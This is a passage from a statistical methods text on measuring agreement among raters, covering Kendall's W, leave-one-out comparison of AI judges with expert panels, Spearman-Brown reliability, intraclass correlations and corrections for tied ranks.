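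A fair comparison correlates each expert with the average of the other fifteen. A rater's leave-one-out correlation equals the rater's mean rho with the others divided by the square root of the others' W. With a mean pairwise rho of 0.158, fifteen raters have a W of about 0.21, so a typical expert's leave-one-out correlation would be about 0.34 (own calculation, which treats the mean scores as if they were mean ranks). The judge's correlation is still much higher, at about twice the typical expert's rather than four and a half times.

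He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, examined this problem in software engineering, where AI judges rate code summaries, code readability and commit messages (programmers' notes on changes to code). Earlier studies had compared the AI judge with the median human rating, which smooths out individual noise, but had compared the humans with one another's noisy ratings. He, Shan and colleagues instead held out each human in turn and measured agreement with the median of the rest, using Krippendorff's alpha. By this measure, the best AI judge from each of three earlier studies scored below the humans overall. On the commit messages that people disputed most, GPT-4 had seemed better than people at judging how well a message explains a change, but the fairer comparison reduced that advantage.

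Holding out a rater has limits in small panels. Three people rated the code summaries, so only two remained to form the reference, and the benchmark was in most cases almost the same as ordinary agreement between humans. He and colleagues think at least four raters are necessary. The method also leaves a small mismatch, because the AI judge is compared with the median of all the raters and each human with the median of the other raters. If the reference were the mean ranks of six raters with a mean pairwise rho of 0.5, an outside judge whose rho with each rater was also 0.5 would gain less than 0.01 in correlation from the sixth rater (own calculation).

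A second bias remains after the correction. Researchers often analyze separately the items on which the humans disagreed, and selecting items this way lowers the humans' measured agreement but not the AI judge's. He et al. tested this by putting a held-out human in the AI judge's place. On the disputed code summaries, the human showed the same kind of apparent advantage over the remaining raters that GPT-4-turbo had shown in judging whether a summary covered the code adequately.

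The choice of benchmark also makes a difference in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026), which expresses agreement as an angle, with smaller angles for closer agreement. Its three human benchmarks are 61.7, 69.1 and 68.6 degrees when humans are compared in pairs, and about five degrees smaller when the comparison is matched to the reference used for the AI judges. An AI judge at 60 degrees would be in closer agreement than the pairwise benchmark of 61.7, but not the matched benchmark of 56.4.

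In *Leveraging a four-quadrant approach for evaluating Redpine Science*, an evaluation of their own company's literature search tool, Dorm and Vesterbacka (2026) compared an AI judge with the leave-one-out consensus of three biomedical experts. They used the intraclass correlation, which, unlike rho, falls when raters put items in the same order but give them different values. The judge scored 0.86, above the experts' own ceiling of 0.74. Dorm and Vesterbacka attribute this partly to disagreement among the experts and call it "alignment with a noisy panel, not superiority to it". Their caution is sound, because a judge that only reproduced the panel's average opinion would outscore most of the panel's members, whose ratings also include their personal departures from that average.

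## Judging the size of W in a panel of about forty

A panel's W can be well above chance and still reflect very little agreement. A significance test compares W with the values that random rankings produce, and a panel of forty passes this test easily. To judge whether W is large, readers need an estimate of the agreement itself, with a margin of error.

### Testing W against chance

When forty raters rank items at random, W averages 0.025. With ten items, its standard deviation is about 0.012 (own calculation), so random rankings almost never produce a W as high as 0.1.

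The usual test converts W to Friedman's chi-square, m(n - 1)W, and compares it with the chi-square distribution with n - 1 degrees of freedom, which describes how the statistic varies when many raters rank at random. For ten items ranked at random, the statistic exceeds 16.9 only 5% of the time. With forty raters, m(n - 1) is 360, so any W above 16.9/360 = 0.047 is significant at the 5% level. The mean pairwise rho at that point is about 0.02. The squared rank differences between two raters from such a panel would add up to about 161 on average, compared with 165 for random rankings (own calculations).

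The threshold falls as the panel grows (own calculations for ten items and the 5% level):

| Raters | Average W from random rankings | Smallest significant W | Mean pairwise rho at that W |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.22 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.094 | 0.046 |
| 40 | 0.025 | 0.047 | 0.023 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.019 | 0.009 |

The seven groups in the 2013 security study show how panel size affects significance. Group G, with five experts, had a W of 0.33 and a chi-square of 14.9, and was the only group not significant at the 5% level. Its mean pairwise rho was 0.16, about seven times the value that would be significant in a panel of forty. Some Delphi surveys define agreement as a W with a p-value below 0.05, which is a very weak standard for a large panel.

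### Permutation and F tests

The chi-square approximation improves as the number of judges grows. Legendre simulated panels of 2 to 30 judges whose rankings of 5 to 100 objects were unrelated, ran each combination 10,000 times, and counted how often the test wrongly found agreement at the 5% level. With fewer than twenty judges, this error rate was too low, however many objects they ranked. With twenty or more, it was almost always consistent with 5%.

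A test that is too cautious also misses real agreement. When Legendre simulated panels of five or ten judges who partly agreed, a permutation test detected the agreement more often than the chi-square test did. The permutation test works as follows:

1. Compute W from the real rankings.
2. Shuffle each rater's ranks at random, separately from the other raters' ranks, so that any remaining agreement is accidental.
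3. Compute W again, and repeat the shuffling many times, for example 9,999.
4. Add the real W to the list of shuffled values. The p-value is the share of the list that is at least as large as the real W.

In Legendre's simulations, the permutation test kept the correct error rate for every panel size. With 9,999 shuffles, the smallest p-value it can give is 0.0001.

An F test needs no shuffling. Kendall and Babington Smith proposed it together with W. It uses the ratio

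F = (m - 1)W / (1 - W),

which compares the spread of the items' mean ranks with the disagreement left among the raters. The degrees of freedom are n - 1 - 2/m for the top of the ratio and m - 1 times that for the bottom. Marozzi (2014), in *Testing for Concordance Between Several Criteria*, extended Legendre's comparison to this test and found that it performs about as well as the permutation test. For five raters and ten items, it lowers the smallest significant W from 0.38 to 0.35, so group G still falls short. For forty raters, the F test and the chi-square test both put the threshold at 0.047 (own calculations).

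The approximations are less accurate for very small p-values. If ten raters rank three items at random, the probability that W is 0.52 or more is 0.0034, calculated by counting every possible set of rankings. The chi-square test gives 0.0055, and the F test, with a small correction because rank sums are whole numbers, gives 0.0025. These differences don't change any conclusion at the 5% level, but they are a reason not to compare tiny p-values from different studies.

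### Significant but weak agreement

Legendre's full set of mite data has roughly the dimensions of a large expert panel, with 35 species as judges and 70 sites as items. W was 0.069, and the permutation test gave a p-value of 0.0001, the smallest possible. The mean pairwise rho was only 0.04 (own calculation). Siegel had suggested in an older textbook that variables with a highly significant W could be pooled into one index. Legendre tried this by summing the 35 species' abundances, but site conditions explained only about 13% of the variation in the total, so the significant W was not enough to make the sum a useful measure.

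Smaller panels can produce the same misreading when they judge many items. Kronfeld, Gogawale and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Stage Agentic Framework for Effective Counter-Narrative Generation and Refinement*, asked five political science students to compare short replies that a language model had written to pro-Russian claims, and derived a ranking from each student's choices. The average W was 0.33, and W exceeded a permutation baseline in eight of nine conditions. The researchers concluded that the agreement was genuine. Chance does not explain the agreement, but five random rankings have an average W of 0.2, and a W of 0.33 corresponds to a mean pairwise rho of only 0.16. For the question of which reply people would be more likely to share, W was 0.24 and the mean pairwise rho about 0.05 (own calculations).

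Kronfeld and colleagues point out that each student saw a given reply only two or three times, so the rankings were noisy and the students' real agreement was probably higher. That is a fair defence, though it does not show how much higher the agreement was.

Another error is to treat the test as evidence that W exceeds some chosen value. Varona and Capretz (2021), in *Using the DELPHI Method for Model for Role Assignment*, asked fifteen software experts to score a proposed way of assessing job candidates on seven criteria. W was 0.688, and they rejected their null hypothesis that W was below 0.5 because the p-value was under 0.001. However, their software tested whether the rankings were random. With fifteen raters and seven items, any W above about 0.25 would have given a p-value under 0.001 (own calculation), so the p-value doesn't show that the underlying agreement is above 0.5.

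Varona and Capretz also concluded that the experts agreed on the validity of the assessment method. But all the scores were between 3 and 5, and W would have been the same if every expert had scored every criterion two points lower.

### A confidence interval for agreement

A confidence interval can address the question that Varona and Capretz asked. The calculation is simplest for the mean pairwise rho, and the result then converts to W. The difficulty is that the pairs of raters overlap, since each rater belongs to m - 1 of them, so the rhos are not independent. The statistician Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1948 that averages over pairs nevertheless follow a bell curve in large samples, and P. K. Sen showed in 1960 how to estimate its width. For a panel, the steps are:

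1. For each rater, average the rhos with all the other raters. Call this r.
2. Compute V, the variance of the m values of r: add up their squared distances from the mean pairwise rho and divide by m - 1.
3. Compute the standard error, 2√(V/m).
4. Add and subtract 1.96 standard errors to get a 95% interval for the mean pairwise rho.

V measures how much raters differ in how well they agree with everyone else. Dividing by m is usual for the standard error of an average. The factor of 2 arises because each rho involves two raters. If one rater's r rises by 0.1, the other raters' values also rise by a total of 0.1, so the panel's average rises by 0.2/m instead of 0.1/m.

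The formula is valid only when the panel has some real agreement. If all the rankings are random, the part of the variation that it estimates is zero and the normal approximation fails, so a permutation test is better.

The panel of thirty-nine security experts, with an estimated W of about 0.46 and a mean pairwise rho of about 0.45, is large enough to estimate an approximate interval this way. Each expert's r is (39c - 1)/38, where c, the expert's contribution to W, equals the published rho times √W. The lowest expert, with a published rho of -0.16, has an r of about -0.14, and the highest, at 0.96, has an r of about 0.64. The standard deviation of all thirty-nine r values is just under 0.2, so the standard error of the mean pairwise rho is about 2 × 0.2/√39, or 0.06. The 95% interval is roughly 0.33 to 0.57 for the mean pairwise rho and 0.35 to 0.58 for W (own calculations).

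The panel's agreement was far above chance, which would give a W of 0.026, but the data are not enough to tell whether W in the wider population of such experts is nearer to a third or a half.

This interval is approximate. Re-ranking the means makes the estimate of W slightly too low, and the bell curve fits only roughly because five experts with very low rhos skew the distribution.

The formula also assumes that the experts are independent draws from one population, although some of them may have worked together. If colleagues agreed with one another much more than with outsiders, the panel would contain less information than thirty-nine independent experts would provide, and the interval would be too narrow. The published figures show little sign of this. The mean rho was about 0.47 across all pairs of experts from the same group, hardly above the 0.45 for the whole panel (own calculations).

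The interval's largest limitation is that it doesn't cover how much W would change with a different set of scenarios. It estimates only how much W might change if other experts of the same kind ranked the same ten.

The standard error also helps with comparing panels. *A Note on Average Tau as a Measure of Concordance* (Hays, 1960) gives the rankings of six objects by two groups of sixteen judges. W is 0.46 in one group and 0.30 in the other, but the difference in agreement is not significant at the 5% level. The mean pairwise rhos are 0.42 and 0.26, each with a standard error of about 0.09, so the standard error of their difference is about 0.125 (the square root of the sum of the squares). The difference of 0.16 is only 1.3 standard errors, and two groups with equal underlying agreement would differ by that much about one time in five. For two panels of forty that vary as the security experts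 did, the mean pairwise rhos would need to be about 0.17 apart for the difference to be significant at the 5% level (own calculation).

### Verbal labels

Many studies skip the interval and translate W into a word. The best-known scale for Delphi surveys comes from Schmidt (1997), in *Managing Delphi Surveys Using Nonparametric Statistical Techniques*. He gave a label for the agreement at five values of W, and a second label for how much confidence to have in the resulting ranks. The last three columns below show the mean pairwise rho that each W implies in panels of different sizes (own calculations):

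| W | Agreement | Confidence in ranks | 5 raters | 10 raters | 40 raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Very weak | None | -0.13 | 0.00 | 0.08 |
| 0.3 | Weak | Low | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.28 |
| 0.5 | Moderate | Fair | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| 0.7 | Strong | High | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| 0.9 | Unusually strong | Very high | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.90 |

The labels for high values of W remain fairly reliable when panel size changes, but those for low values do not. A W of 0.1 is below the level expected by chance in a panel of five, equal to it in a panel of ten, and significantly above it in a panel of forty.

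By contrast, the confidence column is too pessimistic for a large panel when it gives "low" confidence at a W of 0.3. It ignores the number of raters, although the average of forty rankings is much more stable than the average of five.

Some researchers borrow a scale for W from kappa. Kappa measures how often raters place items in the same category, after subtracting the agreement expected by chance, so it is 0 when raters agree only as often as chance predicts. Aleem, Capretz and Ahmed (2015), in *Empirical investigation of key business factors for digital game performance*, surveyed employees of game companies and checked whether colleagues from the same company answered alike. They reported W and kappa for five companies, noted that both run from 0 to 1, and quoted four levels for kappa: poor below 0.44, moderate up to 0.62, substantial up to 0.78 and excellent above that. They gave no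 separate scale for W, but their W values, from 0.63 to 0.74, would all count as substantial on the kappa scale.

Each company supplied between two and five respondents. The published chi-squares are consistent with three respondents per company and 28 questions. If those numbers are right, the mean pairwise rhos were between about 0.45 and 0.61 (own calculations). In a panel of forty, a W of 0.63 would correspond to a mean pairwise rho of 0.62, so "substantial" covers quite different levels of agreement. The borrowed scale fails with two respondents, because W then averages 0.5 by chance and the scale labels that value moderate.

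The cut-off of 0.5 that Varona and Capretz used for acceptable agreement has the same weakness. It corresponds to a mean pairwise rho of 0.25 for three raters but 0.46 for their panel of fifteen (own calculations).

In a panel of forty, the number of raters distorts W very little. W exceeds the mean pairwise rho by (1 - rho-mean)/m, which is at most 0.025 as long as the mean pairwise rho is not negative, so a reader can treat the two as nearly the same number. The boundary between "weak" and "moderate" is still arbitrary, since W also depends on how different the items are. The security panel's W of 0.46 falls just short of Schmidt's "moderate", and its interval runs from near "weak" to between "moderate" and "strong". Reporting W, m, n and the interval is more informative than using any of these labels. If a comparison is needed, another panel that ranked the same items is more useful than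 a general scale.

### More raters or more items

The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of raters. If the spread between raters stayed the same, the margin of error with 160 experts would be half that with thirty-nine, and the interval for the mean pairwise rho would narrow from 0.33–0.57 to about 0.39–0.51. This would give a more precise estimate of how well such experts agree on those ten scenarios.

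It would do almost nothing to show how well they agree on scenarios of that kind in general. A rough calculation gives an idea of that uncertainty. For rankings without ties, the mean pairwise rho is identical to one form of the intraclass correlation, and the standard interval for that coefficient treats the items as a random sample while holding the raters fixed. It assumes bell-shaped measurements, which ranks are not, so the figures below are only a guide (own calculations, starting from a mean pairwise rho of 0.45):

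| Raters | Items | Interval when the items could have been different |
|---|---|---|
| 39 | 10 | 0.27 to 0.74 |
| 160 | 10 | 0.28 to 0.73 |
| 39 | 20 | 0.31 to 0.64 |
| 39 | 40 | 0.35 to 0.58 |

With ten scenarios, more of the uncertainty in W comes from the choice of scenarios than from the choice of experts. Quadrupling the number of experts barely changes the interval for W, while doubling the number of scenarios narrows it by nearly a third.

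Adding items also makes each expert's rho less variable. The rho between two unrelated rankings typically lies about 0.33 from zero for ten items, 0.23 for twenty and 0.14 for fifty. However, experts would find fifty scenarios much harder to rank than ten. Researchers who only need to know how far experts agree on one fixed list, such as the projects competing for a budget, have no reason to lengthen it and should recruit more raters instead.

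## Agreement between raters and the reliability of their average

Adding experts to a panel makes their average ranking more stable, but it does not make the experts agree more. A large panel whose members agree only moderately can therefore produce a ranking that another such panel would closely reproduce. Panel reliability is the expected correlation between the mean rankings of two panels of the same size and kind. For the thirty-nine security experts, the mean pairwise rho was about 0.45 and the panel reliability about 0.97 (own calculation).

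The difference arises because averaging reduces the variance that is particular to each expert. With a mean pairwise rho of 0.45, about 45% of the variance in one expert's ranks reflects a view that experts like these share, and the other 55% is particular to that expert. Averaging thirty-nine rankings keeps the shared 45% but shrinks the individual part to 55/39, or 1.4%. The shared view then accounts for 45/46.4, or 97%, of the variance in the average.

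A single expert's rank for a scenario typically differed by about 2.1 places from the average rank that all such experts would give it, while the panel's mean rank typically differed from that average by about a third of a place (own calculations). Miller and colleagues point out that a single expert might have ranked one scenario anywhere from first to tenth, even though the panel generally considered it easy, so one expert's answer is no basis for consistent security advice.

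Averaging even a few experts' rankings removes much of this scatter. A single expert's ranking had an average correlation of 0.68 with the whole panel's ranking. For the average ranking of five experts picked at random from the thirty-nine, the expected correlation is about 0.91 (own calculation). This is why the seven groups' average rankings looked so alike when the individual rankings did not.

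### The Spearman-Brown formula

A panel's reliability can be calculated from quantities used in earlier sections. Suppose a second panel of m raters ranks the same items, and let v be the variance of a single ranking.

1. The covariance of two single rankings is their rho times v. The covariance of the two panels' mean rankings is the average over all pairs made of one rater from each panel. If the two panels are of the same kind, this average is about rho-mean × v.
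2. The variance of each panel's mean ranking is W × v.
3. A correlation is the covariance divided by the square root of the product of the two variances. Here that is (rho-mean × v)/(W × v), and v cancels.

So

panel reliability = rho-mean / W.

Replacing W with its formula in terms of rho-mean gives

panel reliability = m·rho-mean / (1 + (m - 1)·rho-mean).

This is the Spearman-Brown formula, which Charles Spearman and William Brown published separately in 1910 to predict how much more reliable a test becomes when questions are added. Here the raters take the place of the questions. In the example with three raters and five items, the mean pairwise rho is 0.767 and W is 0.844, so the reliability of the three raters' mean ranking is 0.91.

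The table gives panel reliability for four panel sizes, and the last column shows how many raters a panel needs for a reliability of 0.90 (own calculations).

| Mean pairwise rho | 5 raters | 10 raters | 20 raters | 40 raters | Raters needed for 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.36 | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.82 | 81 |
| 0.3 | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 21 |
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 9 |

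The mean ranking of forty raters who barely agree is about as reliable as that of five raters who agree fairly well. Each added rater also improves reliability by less than the one before. Eleven of the security experts would have been enough for a reliability of 0.90, and doubling the panel from thirty-nine to seventy-eight would have raised it only from 0.97 to 0.98.

A reader who has only a published W and the number of raters can use

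panel reliability = (mW - 1) / ((m - 1)W).

This gives a reliability of 0.95 for group D of the security study and 0.49 for group G. Two panels like group G would produce only moderately similar average rankings of the ten scenarios. When W is below 1/m, its average value for unrelated rankings, the result is negative and should be treated as zero. This is the case for the Princeton wine tasting with a W of 0.04. The Champagne tasting had the same number of tasters and a W of 0.61, which gives a reliability of 0.91 (own calculations).

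A reliability of 0.97 still leaves some of the order uncertain. If the ten scenarios were evenly spaced in the experts' shared view, neighbouring scenarios would differ by about 0.67 in mean rank, and the standard error of that difference with thirty-nine experts would be about 0.51. A second panel would then reverse any given pair of neighbours about one time in eleven, or nearly one of the nine pairs on average (own calculations). The panel's ranking is reliable enough to separate the easy attacks from the hard ones, but not to determine whether a scenario is fourth or fifth.

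### High reliability with little agreement

The reliability of an average rating rises with the number of raters, so it can be high even when raters hardly agree. In *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces*, Kramer, Mileva and Ritchie (2018) asked groups of ten students to rate 200 photographs of faces, with each group rating one trait. One group rated how much each person looked like the student's own mother or father, a question on which students had no reason to agree. For unfamiliar faces, the mean correlation between two raters was 0.08, while Cronbach's alpha, the statistic that most studies of faces report as agreement, was 0.48.

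Cronbach's alpha measures the reliability of the average rating, and on untied ranks it equals panel reliability. With eighty raters instead of ten, alpha for resemblance to a parent would have been about 0.87 (own calculation). The average would be highly reproducible but would give almost no information about whose parents any of the faces resembled. Kramer and colleagues recommend reporting other measures of agreement. Among those they tested, Kendall's W and the mean pairwise correlation separated the traits better than alpha did.

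Averaging ratings also removes real differences of opinion. Every student rated all the photographs twice. For how dominant an unfamiliar face looked, students' second ratings correlated at 0.62 with their own first ratings, but different students' ratings correlated at only 0.37. Much of the disagreement therefore came from stable personal views. An expert panel's average ranking hides such differences too, and a single round of ranking cannot show whether an unusual rank was a mistake or a considered opinion.

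When raters in a small panel agree little, even their average is unreliable. In *How well do large language models answer postoperative lumbar fusion questions?*, three evaluators scored chatbots' answers to questions about recovery from spinal surgery. The reliability of a single rater was 0.250 for accuracy and 0.154 for relevance. The reliability of the three evaluators' mean was 0.500 and 0.353, as the Spearman-Brown formula predicts. The researchers treated their comparisons of the chatbots on relevance, clarity and patient safety as provisional. A reliability of 0.90 for the mean relevance score would have required about fifty evaluators (own calculation).

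*Updated Guidelines on Selecting an Intraclass Correlation Coefficient for Interrater Reliability*, by ten Hove, Jorgensen and van der Ark, bases the choice of which figure to report on who will do the rating in future. A company should use the 0.45 if it plans to consult one security expert, but can rely on the 0.97 if it plans to convene a panel of thirty-nine.

### What the figure assumes

The Spearman-Brown formula is correct only if the raters are interchangeable, judge independently and come from the same population as the next panel.

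Raters are interchangeable if each gives an imperfect reading of the same thing. *Data Aggregation in Team Research* (Nijstad, Homan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of team property. Some, such as team climate, are conditions that all members experience, so each member's answer estimates the same value and disagreement counts as error. Others, such as personality diversity, are summaries that a researcher constructs from members who may well differ. The average is a sensible estimate for the first kind if members agree sufficiently, but not necessarily for the second.

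The thirty-nine experts seem to have answered the same question, since they all ranked the same ten attack scenarios by difficulty. But if the software architects and penetration testers had different attackers in mind, they were answering two different questions. Their average ranking would then mix the two sets of answers, and a high reliability would mean only that another panel with the same mix of experts would produce a similar average.

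Raters who confer add less information than the same number of independent raters. Suppose that forty raters come from eight offices of five, that colleagues always give identical rankings, and that the rho between raters from different offices is 0.3. The mean pairwise rho over the whole panel is 0.37, and the Spearman-Brown formula gives a reliability of 0.96. But the panel has only eight separate opinions, and its mean ranking would correlate at about 0.77 with that of another such panel (own calculations). The security experts ranked under examination conditions, and colleagues agreed barely more than strangers, so this problem was probably small there. It is larger in the last round of a Delphi survey, because the experts have already seen one another's answers.

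The expected correlation of 0.97 between two panels' mean rankings also assumes that the next panel is of the same kind. The security experts all regularly worked with British government systems rated at the same level of business impact. If the mean rho between these experts and a panel of, say, academic researchers were 0.30, and the researchers agreed among themselves as much as the experts did, the correlation between the two mean rankings would be 0.30/0.464, or 0.65 (own calculation). For this reason, Ten Hove and colleagues advise against convenience samples, although few studies use raters drawn at random from any population. They would still treat a convenience sample of raters as a sample from a wider pool, since a repeat of the study would use other people.

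Errors that all the raters share do not cancel in the average, so a highly reliable ranking can still be wrong.

### What ranks discard

Everything so far concerns order. Panel reliability computed from ranks shows whether another panel would put the items in the same order, but not whether it would give them similar values. Suppose that two forecasters estimate the probability of four risks:

| Risk | a | b | c | d |
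|---|---|---|---|---|
| First forecaster | 1% | 2% | 5% | 10% |
| Second forecaster | 10% | 20% | 50% | 80% |

The two forecasters' rankings are identical, so rho and W are both 1. But the second forecaster expects risk d to happen while the first thinks it unlikely, and they would probably recommend very different precautions. Pearson's correlation on the percentages is 0.99 (own calculation), so it doesn't reveal this disagreement either. AgreeStat notes that this correlation can stay high when one rater's scores are always double the other's, but considers this very uncommon in rating data.

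Agreement on order despite a difference in level may be less rare in forecasts of risk, where people's estimates can differ by large factors. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions, gave a median probability of 70% that AI would cause a disaster with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The public's median was 35%. A comparison of rankings would miss this gap in level, though one question cannot show whether the two groups would order several risks alike.

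Absolute agreement means that raters give the same values, not just the same order. Psychologists have argued about this distinction for decades. In a 1992 comment, Kozlowski and Hattrup defended a popular index of agreement against critics who said it did not fit the classical theory of reliability. They argued that the critics had not clearly separated agreement (consensus) from reliability (consistency).

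The main measures that keep the raters' values suit different purposes (own calculations in the last column):

| Measure | When to use it | Value for the two forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Intraclass correlation, consistency form | Only the differences between items matter, and a constant gap between raters is harmless | 0.25 |
| Intraclass correlation, absolute-agreement form | Somebody will act on the values, for example by comparing them with a threshold | 0.12 |
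| Lin's concordance coefficient | Two raters or two instruments measure the same items on a continuous scale | 0.09 |
| r-wg | Several raters score a single item on a scale with a fixed number of steps | Not applicable |

### Intraclass correlation

An intraclass correlation is the share of the variance in the ratings that comes from real differences between the items. *Intraclass correlations* (1979), the standard guide by Patrick Shrout and Joseph Fleiss, distinguishes six forms and bases the choice on the statistical model and the intended use of the results. Ten Hove and colleagues' newer guide asks four questions:

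- Did each rater judge several items, or only one?
- Will anybody use the absolute values, or only compare the items?
- Will future scores come from one rater or from an average?
- Did every rater judge every item?

The choice between the consistency and absolute-agreement forms depends on the second question. Both forms count a rater's particular opinions about particular items as error. The absolute-agreement form also counts differences in the raters' general level, so its value is normally lower.

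The formula for absolute agreement between single raters, which *Quality, Readability, Understandability, and Actionability of AI Chatbots’ Responses* sets out for a study with three evaluators, uses three measures of variation. For the two forecasters, they are (own calculations):

- **B, between items.** The forecasters' averages for the four risks are 5.5, 11, 27.5 and 45. Their variance times the number of raters is 634.8.
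- **R, between raters.** The forecasters' overall averages are 4.5 and 40. The variance of those two numbers times the number of items is 2,520.5.
- **E, the remainder.** This is the variation left after removing the differences between items and between raters, and it is 381.5.

The absolute-agreement form is then

(B - E) / (B + (m - 1)E + m(R - E)/n),

which gives 253.3/2,085.8, or 0.12. Leaving out the last term of the denominator, which holds the difference in level, gives the consistency form, 253.3/1,016.3, or 0.25.

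The second figure is surprisingly low for two people who order the risks identically. A constant gap between raters, such as ten points on every item, does not lower the consistency form, but here the gap grows from 9 points to 70. A high value therefore requires more than the same order, although researchers often describe the consistency form as a measure of order.

The choice of scale also matters. On a logarithmic scale, where going from 1% to 10% counts as much as going from 5% to 50%, the second forecaster is higher by a nearly constant amount. The consistency form rises to 0.99, while the absolute-agreement form reaches only 0.27 (own calculations). The logarithmic result seems the better description for rare events, where people tend to think in multiples. The two forecasters agree on the relative risks but disagree about the overall level.

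Ranking removes differences between raters in average and spread, because every rater who ranks n items without ties uses the numbers 1 to n. The consistency form of the intraclass correlation for a single rater then equals the mean pairwise rho, and the form for the average of m raters equals panel reliability. Organisers cannot recover the raters' original levels from the ranks, so if they want this information they must also ask the experts for values.

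Two raters and four items are enough for an illustration but not for a study. *Updated Guidelines* recommends at least three raters for an accurate estimate. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* repeats advice to also use at least thirty varied items. Variety matters because an intraclass correlation, like W, falls when the items are nearly alike, even if the raters are equally precise.

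### Lin's coefficient and r-wg

Lin's concordance coefficient is the ordinary correlation between two sets of scores, lowered if the sets differ in average or spread. It equals twice the covariance, divided by the sum of the two variances and the squared difference between the two averages. For the forecasters, that is 190/(12.25 + 750 + 1,260.25), or 0.09. The coefficient is usually close to the absolute-agreement intraclass correlation, and AgreeStat presents it as an option for researchers who cannot use an intraclass correlation.

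All these coefficients describe agreement over a whole list of items. The index r-wg, which Lawrence James and colleagues introduced in 1984, describes agreement about one item, so it can show which items a panel disputes. It compares the variance of the raters' scores with the variance that would result if they chose every step of the scale equally often. O'Neill (2017), in *An Overview of Interrater Agreement on Likert Scales for Researchers and Practitioners*, gives the formula:

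r-wg = 1 - (observed variance) / ((A² - 1)/12),

where A is the number of steps. On a five-point scale, the variance from random choice is 2.

If 28 of 40 raters give an item a 4 and the other 12 give it a 5, the variance is 0.215 and r-wg is 0.89 (own calculation). As the earlier Delphi example showed, a panel that answers every item this way can still have a W close to zero. Its members agree on the values but not on the order of the items, which is the opposite of the two forecasters' case.

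O'Neill lists several weaknesses of r-wg. Few people who answer carelessly choose all points on the scale equally often, so the comparison with random choice may be unrealistic. Scores near the end of a scale have less room to vary, which raises r-wg even when consensus is no greater. The index can fall below zero when raters gather at opposite ends of the scale. James and colleagues advised researchers to reset such values to zero, which discards the evidence of a split. The usual cut-off for acceptable agreement, 0.70, has little justification, and according to O'Neill its origin amounted to "no more than a phone call".

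## Tied ranks and coarse rating scales

A rater who scores ten items on a five-point scale can use at most five different scores, so some items must tie. Ties also arise when raters name only their top three items, and when items have the same average rank in a group. In the 2013 security study, groups D and G each had tied scenarios after Miller and colleagues averaged the members' ranks.

The standard treatment gives each tied item the midrank, which is the average of the ranks that the tied items would have filled. Suppose a rater scores items a to e as 5, 4, 4, 2 and 2. Items b and c would have filled ranks 2 and 3, so each gets 2.5, and d and e each get 4.5. The ranks are then 1, 2.5, 2.5, 4.5 and 4.5. They add up to 15, the same as the ranks 1 to 5, which is a quick check on the ranking.

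Other ways of numbering ties fail this check. A sports table would show 1, 2, 2, 4 and 4. Romano, Coraggio and colleagues (2026), in *Kemeny median rankings with ties under constraints on the buckets*, number the places without gaps, which would give 1, 2, 2, 3 and 3. Both describe an order clearly, but the numbers need converting to midranks before anyone computes rho or W.

### Spearman's rho with ties

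The shortcut formula for rho fails with ties because ties reduce the sum of a rater's squared distances from the mean rank. For five items, this sum is 10 without ties but only 9 for the rater above. If a second rater ranks the same items 2, 1, 3, 5 and 4, the squared rank differences add up to 4 and the shortcut gives 0.80. The correct value, the ordinary correlation of the midranks, is 0.79 (own calculations).

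The error grows with the number of ties. Suppose two raters each sort ten items into a better half and a worse half, with midranks of 3 and 8. If their better halves share three items, the shortcut gives 0.39 and the correct rho is 0.20. If the two halves are reversed, the shortcut gives -0.52 instead of -1 (own calculations). *Loss Data Analytics* (2018), an actuarial textbook, shows that the R function *cor* calculates the full correlation on midranks with its Spearman option selected.

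### The correction for W

Ties also reduce the largest value that S, the spread of the rank sums, can take. The uncorrected formula for W still divides by the maximum for untied ranks, so W comes out too low. The corrected formula is

W = 12S / (m²(n³ - n) - mT),

where T is the sum of t³ - t over every group of t tied items in every rater's ranking. A pair of tied items adds 6 to T, a group of five adds 120 and a group of nine adds 720, so one large group matters much more than several small ones.

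If m raters all sort ten items into the same two tied groups of five, the rank sums are 3m and 8m. Each is 2.5m from their mean, so the sum of squared deviations, S, is 62.5m². The uncorrected W is 750/990, or 0.76, although the raters agree completely. The tie correction, T, is 240m, and subtracting mT reduces the denominator from 990m² to 750m², which gives a corrected W of 1.

If all the raters name the same top item and tie the other nine, the midranks are 1 and 6, and S is 22.5m². The uncorrected W is 270/990, or 0.27. The tie correction reduces the denominator from 990 to 270, so W is again 1.

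The correction is often small. In an example from Real Statistics, a website with an add-in for Excel, seven judges rank eight films, six of them with ties. T is 60, and the correction raises W only from 0.635 to 0.646 (own calculation). A reader who knows T can correct a published W by dividing it by 1 - T/(m(n³ - n)).

Applied studies don't always give the right formula for tied ranks. Rho allows ties if it is computed on midranks, but *Tractor Service Utilization, Profitability, and Adoption Determinants Among Smallholder Maize Farmers* (2024), which asked Ghanaian farmers to rank the obstacles to hiring a tractor, prefers W on the grounds that W allows ties and rho does not. Its formula for W has no tie correction.

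Ties also affect the significance tests. *On measuring divergence for magnetic field modeling* (2020) warns that the uncorrected formula for W and its p-value are valid only without ties. Friedman's chi-square should therefore use the corrected W. The permutation test gives the same p-value with the corrected or uncorrected W, because shuffling a rater's midranks keeps the groups of ties intact and so, as Legendre notes, leaves T unchanged.

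### Full agreement on very little

A corrected W of 1 means that the raters gave identical answers, but those answers may contain little information. The table shows how much a rater can express about ten items in different formats (own calculations). If all the raters agree, the corrected W is 1 in every row.

| Each rater's ranking of ten items | Uncorrected W if all agree | Number of possible answers |
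|---|---|---|
| Ten separate ranks | 1.00 | 3,628,800 |
| Five pairs of tied items | 0.97 | 113,400 |
| Top three in order, other seven tied | 0.66 | 720 |
| Two tied halves | 0.76 | 252 |
| One top item, other nine tied | 0.27 | 10 |

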